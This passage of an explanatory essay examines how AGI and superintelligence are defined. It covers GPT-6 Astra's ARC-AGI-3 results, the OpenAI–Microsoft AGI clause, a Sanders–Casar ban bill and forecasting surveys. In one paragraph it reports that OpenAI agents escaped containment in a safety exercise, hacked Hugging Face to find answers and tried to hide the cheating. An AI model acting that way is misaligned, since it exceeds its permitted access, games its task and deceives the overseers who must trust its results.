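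ARC Prize uses its standard harness because it is the same for every company's model and leaves the choice of notes to the model. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is reasonable, since a person who knew she was about to lose her memory could still leave herself good notes. Brockman told Stratechery that it was a detail whether a system kept its memories in a scratchpad or in the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the difference important and count such workarounds as "capability contortions".

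The 99.9% score is the better guide to what a customer can get from the product, while 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's launch post mixed the two kinds of score by listing Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison, as The Next Web says, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. A better harness would not have closed the gap for Sol, whose score on the public games rose only from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the two settings.

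A result from Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, is harder for Huang to explain. Its developers ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in their own harness and report that its score rose from 30.16% to 99.95%. If a nearly perfect score meant that AGI had arrived, Opus 5 could also be called AGI, and it was on sale before Astra.

ARC Prize did not draw that conclusion about either model. It called Astra's result a major milestone. In the adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which the foundation had not expected so soon. But ARC Prize wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and said it had warned at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently.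 Learning small grid games quickly is one part of that ability.

### Disagreements about Astra and about the word

Some of Brockman's critics doubted that Astra could do everything his claim implied. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that it was a genuine advance. He was pleased that it solved the games by writing compact symbolic rules for how each one worked, an approach he had recommended for years. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. People can check both predictions without agreeing on what AGI means.

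No amount of testing would settle other disagreements. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had already arrived. As Musser explains it, their argument starts from the fact that developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas thinks this task is special because doing it well requires knowing a great deal about the world. Once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do anything they can describe, so there is no fixed limit to what it can attempt.

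One objection is that language doesn't work this way in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. That may be right, but the argument only establishes breadth, so anyone who thinks AGI must also do most things well can accept every step and still reject the conclusion. On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, AGI arrived several years before Brockman said it had.

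Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. Astra's scores don't measure this. Even if Astra passed every test in the AGI Society's comparison, Bach could still deny that it was truly intelligent, because he objects to how much text and computing power it needed.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, is harder to classify. After using Astra, he said that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. This is weak criticism, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel does, but faster, would be AGI by most definitions. He also said that Astra lacked a creative spark. He may have been predicting what it will never produce or setting a condition for calling something AGI, and no one can tell which until he says what would count as a spark.

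Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. She is right that there is no stable definition, but without one, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

### Settling the definition first

A few months before the launch, Aguilera Briones had proposed that institutions such as regulators rate the competing definitions of AGI on five criteria before judging whether it has arrived. They would also ask who wrote each definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold.

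As evidence that this is necessary, Aguilera Briones cites the 2023 "Sparks" paper, in which a team at Microsoft claimed to see early signs of AGI in GPT-4. In Aguilera Briones's account, people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. The dispute over Astra fits this account only partly, because Marcus and Walsh were also arguing about what Astra could do. Agreeing on a definition would not have settled how often it fails outside the tests.

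Aguilera Briones's procedure does not score purely rhetorical uses of the term, and Huang's post, three words with no definition, would surely count as one. Judging a claim may not require settling the definition for everyone first. A court or regulator whose decision depends on whether AGI exists does need a fixed meaning, and Aguilera Briones limits the argument to such cases. For everyone else, it would be enough for the person making the claim to say what it meant.

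The bet between Marcus and Brundage shows how that can work. They disagreed about how fast AI was improving, but they wrote down ten tasks, a deadline and the stakes without having to agree on what intelligence is. Some of the wording is still vague, so somebody will have to decide whether a screenplay is "Oscar-caliber".

### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse skeptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. The consultancy Forrester makes this charge in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester agrees with Huang's conclusion but thinks his claim sounds more like marketing than measurement. Marcus had replied to Huang within hours, complaining that there were "no evidence and no definitions" and that a scientific question was being taken over "by corporate fiat". Forrester objects that Marcus helped to write a definition of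 AGI and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence.

The dates don't support the charge that Marcus moved the goalposts. He published the ten tasks in December 2024 and the definition in October 2025, so he didn't invent a harder test in response to Astra passing an easier one. Nobody had published a score for Astra on the easier one. But Forrester has a point, because Marcus had put his name to two standards of very different difficulty and answered Huang with the harder one.

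ARC Prize is a more complicated case. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor reported that, according to the foundation, the test would provide a warning when true AGI arrived. A reader who remembered that could feel cheated in September. Chollet himself made a more modest claim at the time, that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize said the same about Astra. The foundation admits one mistake, which was expecting the number of actions to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

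ARC Prize's next tests may cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. The 500 members of the public who set the baseline for the games might do badly at both. If so, ARC Prize would be testing for something beyond ordinary human ability and would have to explain how that fits its definition of AGI.

Raising the standard is reasonable when a machine's success reveals a flaw in the test, as Deep Blue's did with chess, but discarding a test without saying what was wrong with it is less reasonable. Some old standards were already high. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease a car, get into fights and handle office politics. Astra falls short of that standard without any new requirement,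 because it has no hands and can't grease a car by itself.

People who announce AGI can also change their standard for it. In March Huang's standard was a billion-dollar company, but by September he had stopped mentioning it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company has a benchmark for such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left out GDPval.

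## AGI and superintelligence defined in a contract and a bill

Since 2019, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI had treated AGI as an event that would end some of Microsoft's rights. Payments between the companies stopped depending on AGI only in April 2026. As a result, Microsoft's income did not depend on whether Astra met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, though it would have a year earlier. In the month of Astra's release, two members of Congress proposed prison sentences for building superintelligence. Both the contract and the bill required turning a disputed word into a rule that a court could enforce.

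### "Most economically valuable work"

To count as AGI under OpenAI's 2018 charter, systems must be "highly autonomous" and must "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it.

Lawyers could argue about every part of the definition. A system that books freight on its own but needs a person to approve each payment might or might not be "highly autonomous". "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, so a program that translates contracts slightly worse than a specialist, at a hundredth of the price, outperforms her on cost but not on quality.

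"Most economically valuable work" is harder still, because it depends on how people count work. Suppose office work takes up 40% of working hours and earns 60% of wages. A system that did all of it better than people would do most work measured by wages, but not by hours. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, presumably doesn't count.

The list of jobs also changes as machines improve. People once earned a living doing sums by hand, but hardly anyone pays for that now. AI could eventually do most of the jobs that existed in 2018, if evaluators use that list. But if they update the list every year, they will keep dropping work that machines have made cheap and adding the work people have moved on to, which machines will tend not to be able to do yet. A system could then replace nearly every job on the original list without meeting the definition.

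OpenAI has also defined AGI more simply, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet this definition and still do little paid work, because it has no body or nobody allows it to act alone. A system that was cheaper than people and ran around the clock could do most paid work without being smarter than the people it replaced.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

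OpenAI used to state on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. In principle, the board could have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from the company's best technology by declaring that OpenAI had attained AGI.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer end the arrangement just by giving an impressive demonstration.

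The profit test was clearer than the charter's definition, but someone might still have had to judge a forecast, because the test reportedly covered what OpenAI's systems could earn as well as what they had earned. It also had little to do with generality. A narrow program for placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do anything a person can would fail the test if OpenAI gave it away.

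The companies changed the terms again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

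A lot of money could still have depended on the panel's decision. If OpenAI owed 20% of its revenue and took in $50 billion a year, for example, a finding of AGI one year earlier would have saved it $10 billion. The companies did not publish a definition for the panel to apply, so experts who accepted Agüera y Arcas's argument from breadth might have verified AGI at their first meeting, while those who agreed with Chollet might have refused for years.

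On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. On 27 April they amended the contract so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a programmer who compared the two announcements on his blog, concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as far as he could tell. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of analysts who follow the company, reads the phrase the same way. The contract is private, so it may still mention AGI, but neither the payments nor the license to models and products now depends on whether OpenAI achieves AGI.

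| Terms | Who decides whether it is AGI | What AGI would change | Who gains from an early finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the new technology | OpenAI |
| Profit test, reported in 2024 | OpenAI, within a financial limit | Much the same | OpenAI, but only once about $100 billion in profit is within reach |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, outside experts verify | Revenue payments and research rights end | OpenAI, though Microsoft keeps the models |
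| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing in the published payment or license terms | Neither, under those terms |

Both companies gained something by giving up the clause. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* explains that OpenAI can now serve its products through any cloud provider, while Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive. The payments OpenAI still owes Microsoft are capped, but a panel of experts can no longer end them early. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that Microsoft now profits mainly as a large shareholder. A shareholder would normally be pleased if the company built AGI, but the old terms gave Microsoft a reason to hope that AGI would go unrecognized.

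The immediate pressure for a new deal may have had little to do with AGI. According to Directions on Microsoft, Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's cloud agreement with Amazon. The companies may have dropped the clause only because they were already renegotiating everything else.

### Whether definitions follow interests

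In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and Bender, who also wrote the book *The AI Con* together, argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. They cite the charter, the $100 billion figure, and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.

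The profit test is their best example. It sets the threshold for general intelligence at the sum owed to OpenAI's early investors, which nobody studying minds would have chosen. That threshold makes sense only as a way to set how much those investors should receive before OpenAI may withhold its technology.

The charter fits their argument less well. OpenAI published it in 2018, when it was a nonprofit and had not yet agreed to any terms with Microsoft that depended on AGI. The wording may still have been useful to OpenAI, since a definition based on economic value would appeal to donors and future investors. But the charter also promised that OpenAI would stop competing if a rival was close to building AGI first, which could have been very expensive. A company that chose a definition only for profit would have left out that promise or set the threshold so high that no rival could come near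 it.

It is also hard to predict from their argument which definition a contract will contain, because OpenAI stood to gain from a low threshold and Microsoft from a high one. The terms they agreed on show how much each could get out of the other, so we also need to know who had the stronger position.

Defenders of the profit test can reply that a contract needs some trigger. When one company buys another, the price often depends on the acquired business's sales over the following years. Both sides push for a definition of "sales" that favors them, but accountants can still apply the one they agree on. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a definition of AGI isn't false just because its author has a stake in it. As a contract trigger, the profit test was better than the charter's definition because an accountant could largely determine whether it had been met.

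This reply justifies using the test as a trigger, but not calling it AGI. The companies could have written "the date on which investors can expect $100 billion" without mentioning intelligence. Calling it AGI let OpenAI present a financial arrangement as a safeguard for humanity. Hanna and Bender have a point here when they compare the awe that "AGI" is meant to inspire with the awe that "AI" inspired before advertisers overused it.

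Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" four months after the clause had ended, although OpenAI had more contractual reason to announce AGI while doing so could end its obligations to Microsoft. This suggests that companies' use of the term doesn't always follow their contracts. OpenAI may have had other reasons by then, such as its coming share sale. It may also have kept quiet earlier to avoid a fight with Microsoft. Or perhaps Astra was simply a better model. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that in April, the month the clause ended, Altman published new principles for the company that focused more on the present and less on a future AGI than the charter had.

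### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. It had not passed by early December. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

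The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules and decide which advanced systems companies may release. Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system would qualify if it could "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in many different fields, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it were capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

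The words "match or" set the bar for superintelligence at roughly the standard Hendrycks and colleagues use for AGI. Most people who distinguish the two terms think superintelligence must go well beyond that. Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his claim about Astra on the day the senator announced the ban. Anyone who agreed with him would have had trouble denying that Astra was superintelligence under the summary, and so a product the ban would cover.

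Accounts of the introduced bill describe a higher standard, under which matching human performance would no longer be enough. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must either beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A court would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with and how to divide up the domains before counting them, as researchers do.

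The second way avoids those questions because it doesn't depend on how clever the system is in general. It also fits the sponsors' stated aim better. They describe the danger as "machines humans cannot control" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A machine might be uncontrollable and still be worse than people at poetry and tax law. But regulators can't safely run a direct test of whether a system is able to overthrow humanity, so they would have to infer that from smaller experiments.

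The word "superintelligence" became more confusing that month, when President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in their own language. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. A week earlier, Trump had said that "artificial" made AI "sound fake", which is close to the definition Herbert Simon found in his dictionary.

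### Applying the bill to models in use

Sanders and Casar also proposed to ban systems that show early signs of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six the bill lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions.

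According to Reason, nobody could legally develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits. A model could therefore be illegal even if it was far from superintelligent.

Anthropic's current models are a good test of the first trait. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that those models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People could argue about whether this means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, and Reason points out that this word has no such qualifier. The bill's sponsors had announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

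OpenAI's agents appear to have shown two of the other traits, hacking and deceiving humans, and either would be enough to meet the definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand of them escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating.

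A company's lawyers might read the first trait more narrowly, taking automating "the process" of AI research to mean doing all of it, from choosing the question to training the new model. A system that only writes code and runs experiments would then not qualify. That reading is reasonable, but the sponsors' description of today's models makes it harder to defend. Reason's conclusion that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models is probably right, at least for those that have shown several of the traits.

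The penalties make the wording matter more. People could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face what they call "the corporate death penalty". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer on trial can't renegotiate a statute the way OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their definition of AGI when it no longer suited them. American courts can also strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

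### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar might not see the effect on current models as a mistake, because they cited those models' abilities as a reason to act. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. Casar objected to voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

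ABC News reports that employees at several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who said he was not speaking for his employer. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a more measured approach was necessary.

Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, so a useful model might be kept. This may be possible for some capabilities, but the ability to do AI research is difficult to remove, because a model that writes good software for hospitals can probably also write good software for training models.

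Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* accepts that people dispute the definition of superintelligence and treats this as a reason to bring in regulators now. It credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with observing that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. He argues that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

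He is right about other laws. No statute lists every unsafe medicine, and regulators decide drug by drug. But a drug company normally learns the regulator's decision before it sells anything. Reason's objection would be much weaker if developers committed a crime only by defying the department's ruling on a particular system. As for acting early, a broad definition reduces the risk of missing a dangerous system but increases the risk of banning a harmless one. People will accept many more mistaken bans if they expect superintelligence to be catastrophic than if they expect it to bring great benefits.

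Hanna and Bender's argument about interests applies here too. Sanders and Casar want to stop companies from building such systems, and a broad definition suits that purpose, just as a high profit threshold suited Microsoft. This is a reason to read the definition closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers can avoid defining intelligence by regulating something they can count. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developers must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply these rules to models below the threshold.

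The Sanders bill uses the same number for a different purpose. Stan reports that the bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, while the permanent ban depends on comparing a system's abilities with people's.

For most language models, developers can estimate the number of operations before they start:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word-pieces in the training text

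The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion word-pieces takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion word-pieces takes about 1.2 × 10^25, just over. A developer can therefore know which rule applies without assessing the model's intelligence, and an inspector can check the answer against records of the computers used.

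The weakness is that regulators care about what a model can do, which the number of operations used to train it doesn't measure directly. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and regulators then have to decide whether to count the operations used to train the large one. A better harness adds no training operations, although one raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than half. A small model built only to design toxins or break into computers could be dangerous even if training it took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations.

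In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have covered AI models largely according to the computing power and money spent on training them. *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's study of a later bill, quotes his complaint that the solution was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology. A threshold written into a statute does that badly unless the legislature lets someone change it.

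A count of operations is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine, but it is poor evidence that a particular model is dangerous. The same is true of a loose definition of superintelligence. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a bill that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a year before the Sanders bill. Hawley's bill would have the government assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. "Match or exceed" is less troubling in Hawley's bill because the consequence for a borderline model is an assessment.

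Two House members, one from each party, would avoid the comparison with humans. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, their bill would monitor how well the most advanced systems can do AI research on their own, including unreleased systems that companies use internally. That ability is essentially the first trait on Sanders and Casar's list. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. He will need to define that term first, because according to Reason, his own bill uses it once without a definition.

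## How the definition changes the forecast

Forecasters have the same problem as lawmakers, because they can't predict when AGI will arrive without deciding what would count. Aguilera Briones observes that people who think AGI is already here and people who think it is decades away often argue from overlapping evidence. A researcher could measure how much the definition matters by randomly assigning different definitions to similar people and comparing the dates they predict, which a large 2023 survey did almost by accident.

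### Every task or every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person received a randomly chosen version of a question, so the groups should have held similar views on average.

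One group predicted when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which was the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence. The other group predicted the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

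| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues got the dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The last two rows are raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis. They show that the gap exists even without curve fitting.

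The researchers forecast full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, a gap that is hard to justify logically. A nurse's job is made up of tasks, and coordinating them over a twelve-hour shift is also a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the nurse's job, and the same goes for every other occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

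Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much unless researchers expected a disaster to delay automation by most of a century. The people asked about occupations may also have been more cautious because they had just thought about hard cases. They had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

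An early version of the paper suggested that some people didn't consider physical work until they read the word "occupation", or predicted when employers would adopt the machines despite the instructions. Researchers may also have taken a "task" to be short and well specified, whereas most jobs include responsibilities that nobody has written down. In that case, the two groups could have agreed that machines would do well-specified work by the 2040s and messy jobs much later. Asking the same people both questions could test this.

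The date for occupations is also the less reliable of the two. Half the respondents gave probabilities for set dates no more than 50 years away, so 2116 depends heavily on a curve that extends their answers beyond those dates. Adamczewski finds that, by much the same method, full automation doesn't become 80% likely until 2843. Respondents were also split, with many thinking full automation by 2100 was nearly impossible and many others thinking it was nearly certain.

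Adamczewski found that others had reported 2047 far more widely than 2116. To prevent selective quotation, he combined the two sets of answers and got a 50% chance by 2073. But this date is a compromise between forecasts that contradict each other if "task" and "occupation" mean what the survey intended. Readers also can't tell from it which kind of automation to expect in 2073.

### Earlier rounds and a newer panel

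Grace and colleagues had found a similar gap in both earlier rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which 352 researchers answered in 2016.

| Survey | 50% chance of every task by | 50% chance of every occupation by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Both then moved earlier in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers' specific predictions don't fit their general ones very well either. Grace and colleagues compare later forecasts for 18 particular tasks with those from 2016. Later respondents expected 15 of these tasks to take longer than the 2016 respondents had, even though by 2023 they gave an earlier date for machines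 mastering every task.

A looser definition doesn't always produce an earlier forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, in which machines only had to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same date as others gave for the stricter definition in 2016 and 2022. They may have been responding to the general idea of human-level AI without paying much attention to "almost".

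These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had produced and formally checked a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts had not posted the results on its blog by May 2026.

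A newer survey covers a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
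- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

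The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

This definition is easier to meet than the 2023 one because it excludes physical work and lets machines cost more than people. The forecast date is still slightly later, although AI had improved greatly in the meantime. The two surveys asked different people, and the newer panel also had to predict its own agreement. A footnote to the same post confusingly describes the standard as "top human performance", which is much harder to beat than the 90th percentile.

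### Two lists of tests

The forecasting website Metaculus has had two questions about AGI open since 2020, one about "weakly general" AI and the other about "general" AI. Both use a list of tests instead of a general comparison with people. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the rules for the "general" AI question.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
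| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Average 90% on exam questions in many subjects |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve programming problems like those in job interviews |
| Practical test | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, using suitable robotic equipment |

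Each list applies to a single unified system, so a developer can't pass by bundling together four specialized programs. The median forecasts have moved back and forth:

| Approximate date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | May 2027 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
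| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The forecast date for general AI moved later by three years and then returned to where it started. Neither question had resolved by the autumn of 2026. The forecasts are very uncertain. In the last snapshot with both questions, Metaculus gave a range of September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

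People disagree about how close the first question is to resolving. In a February 2026 post relayed by Blockchain News, Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick said he thought AI had already met three of the four criteria, leaving only the Atari game. But the conversation test is also hard to settle, because nobody has held the Loebner contest for years. Metaculus has explained that a substitute would need reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine.

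If Mollick was right, a forecast of September 2027 is mostly a prediction about when someone will run an acceptable test with one old video game and publish the result, and is little guide to when AI will become broadly capable. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar grid games doesn't count because the rules require that particular video game, and a developer may see no reason to train a system to play it.

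The date for general AI may similarly depend on robots. The model car is the only item on the list that requires physical work, so a system could excel at every office job and still fail. In other ways the test is surprisingly easy, since the car and the conversation each require only one successful demonstration. The panel's definition of AGI, by contrast, excludes physical work but requires a system to do well in every non-physical occupation, which probably helps explain why the date is 2050 and not 2030.

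Metaculus can also resolve the second question without seeing the tests, based on a credible statement from the developer or, if people dispute the result, a committee vote. OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" wouldn't qualify as such a statement, because it doesn't mention the four criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same rules, copied from Metaculus.

### Disagreements about the word and about the future

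Shane Legg and his DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis seem to expect AGI at slightly different times. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, a figure he called provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, which he distinguishes from matching the most exceptional human achievements.

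Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, which would be late 2028 to late 2029. Todd notes that earlier that year Hassabis had said about five years.

Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system trained on modern books could simply repeat Einstein's answer, so the cutoff helps separate discovery from memory. But much less text survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. The examiners would also have to keep out later material and avoid hinting at the answer in their questions. Hardly any individual could pass the test, although humans collectively can, and Hassabis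 seems to have that collective range in mind.

Legg and Hassabis may not disagree about the future. A system could meet Legg's standard in 2027 and Hassabis's in 2029, and both men would be right. Someone could check whether they disagree by asking each for a date under the other's definition.

| Forecast | What the AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Mental work that people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
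| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 | Beat humans at every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
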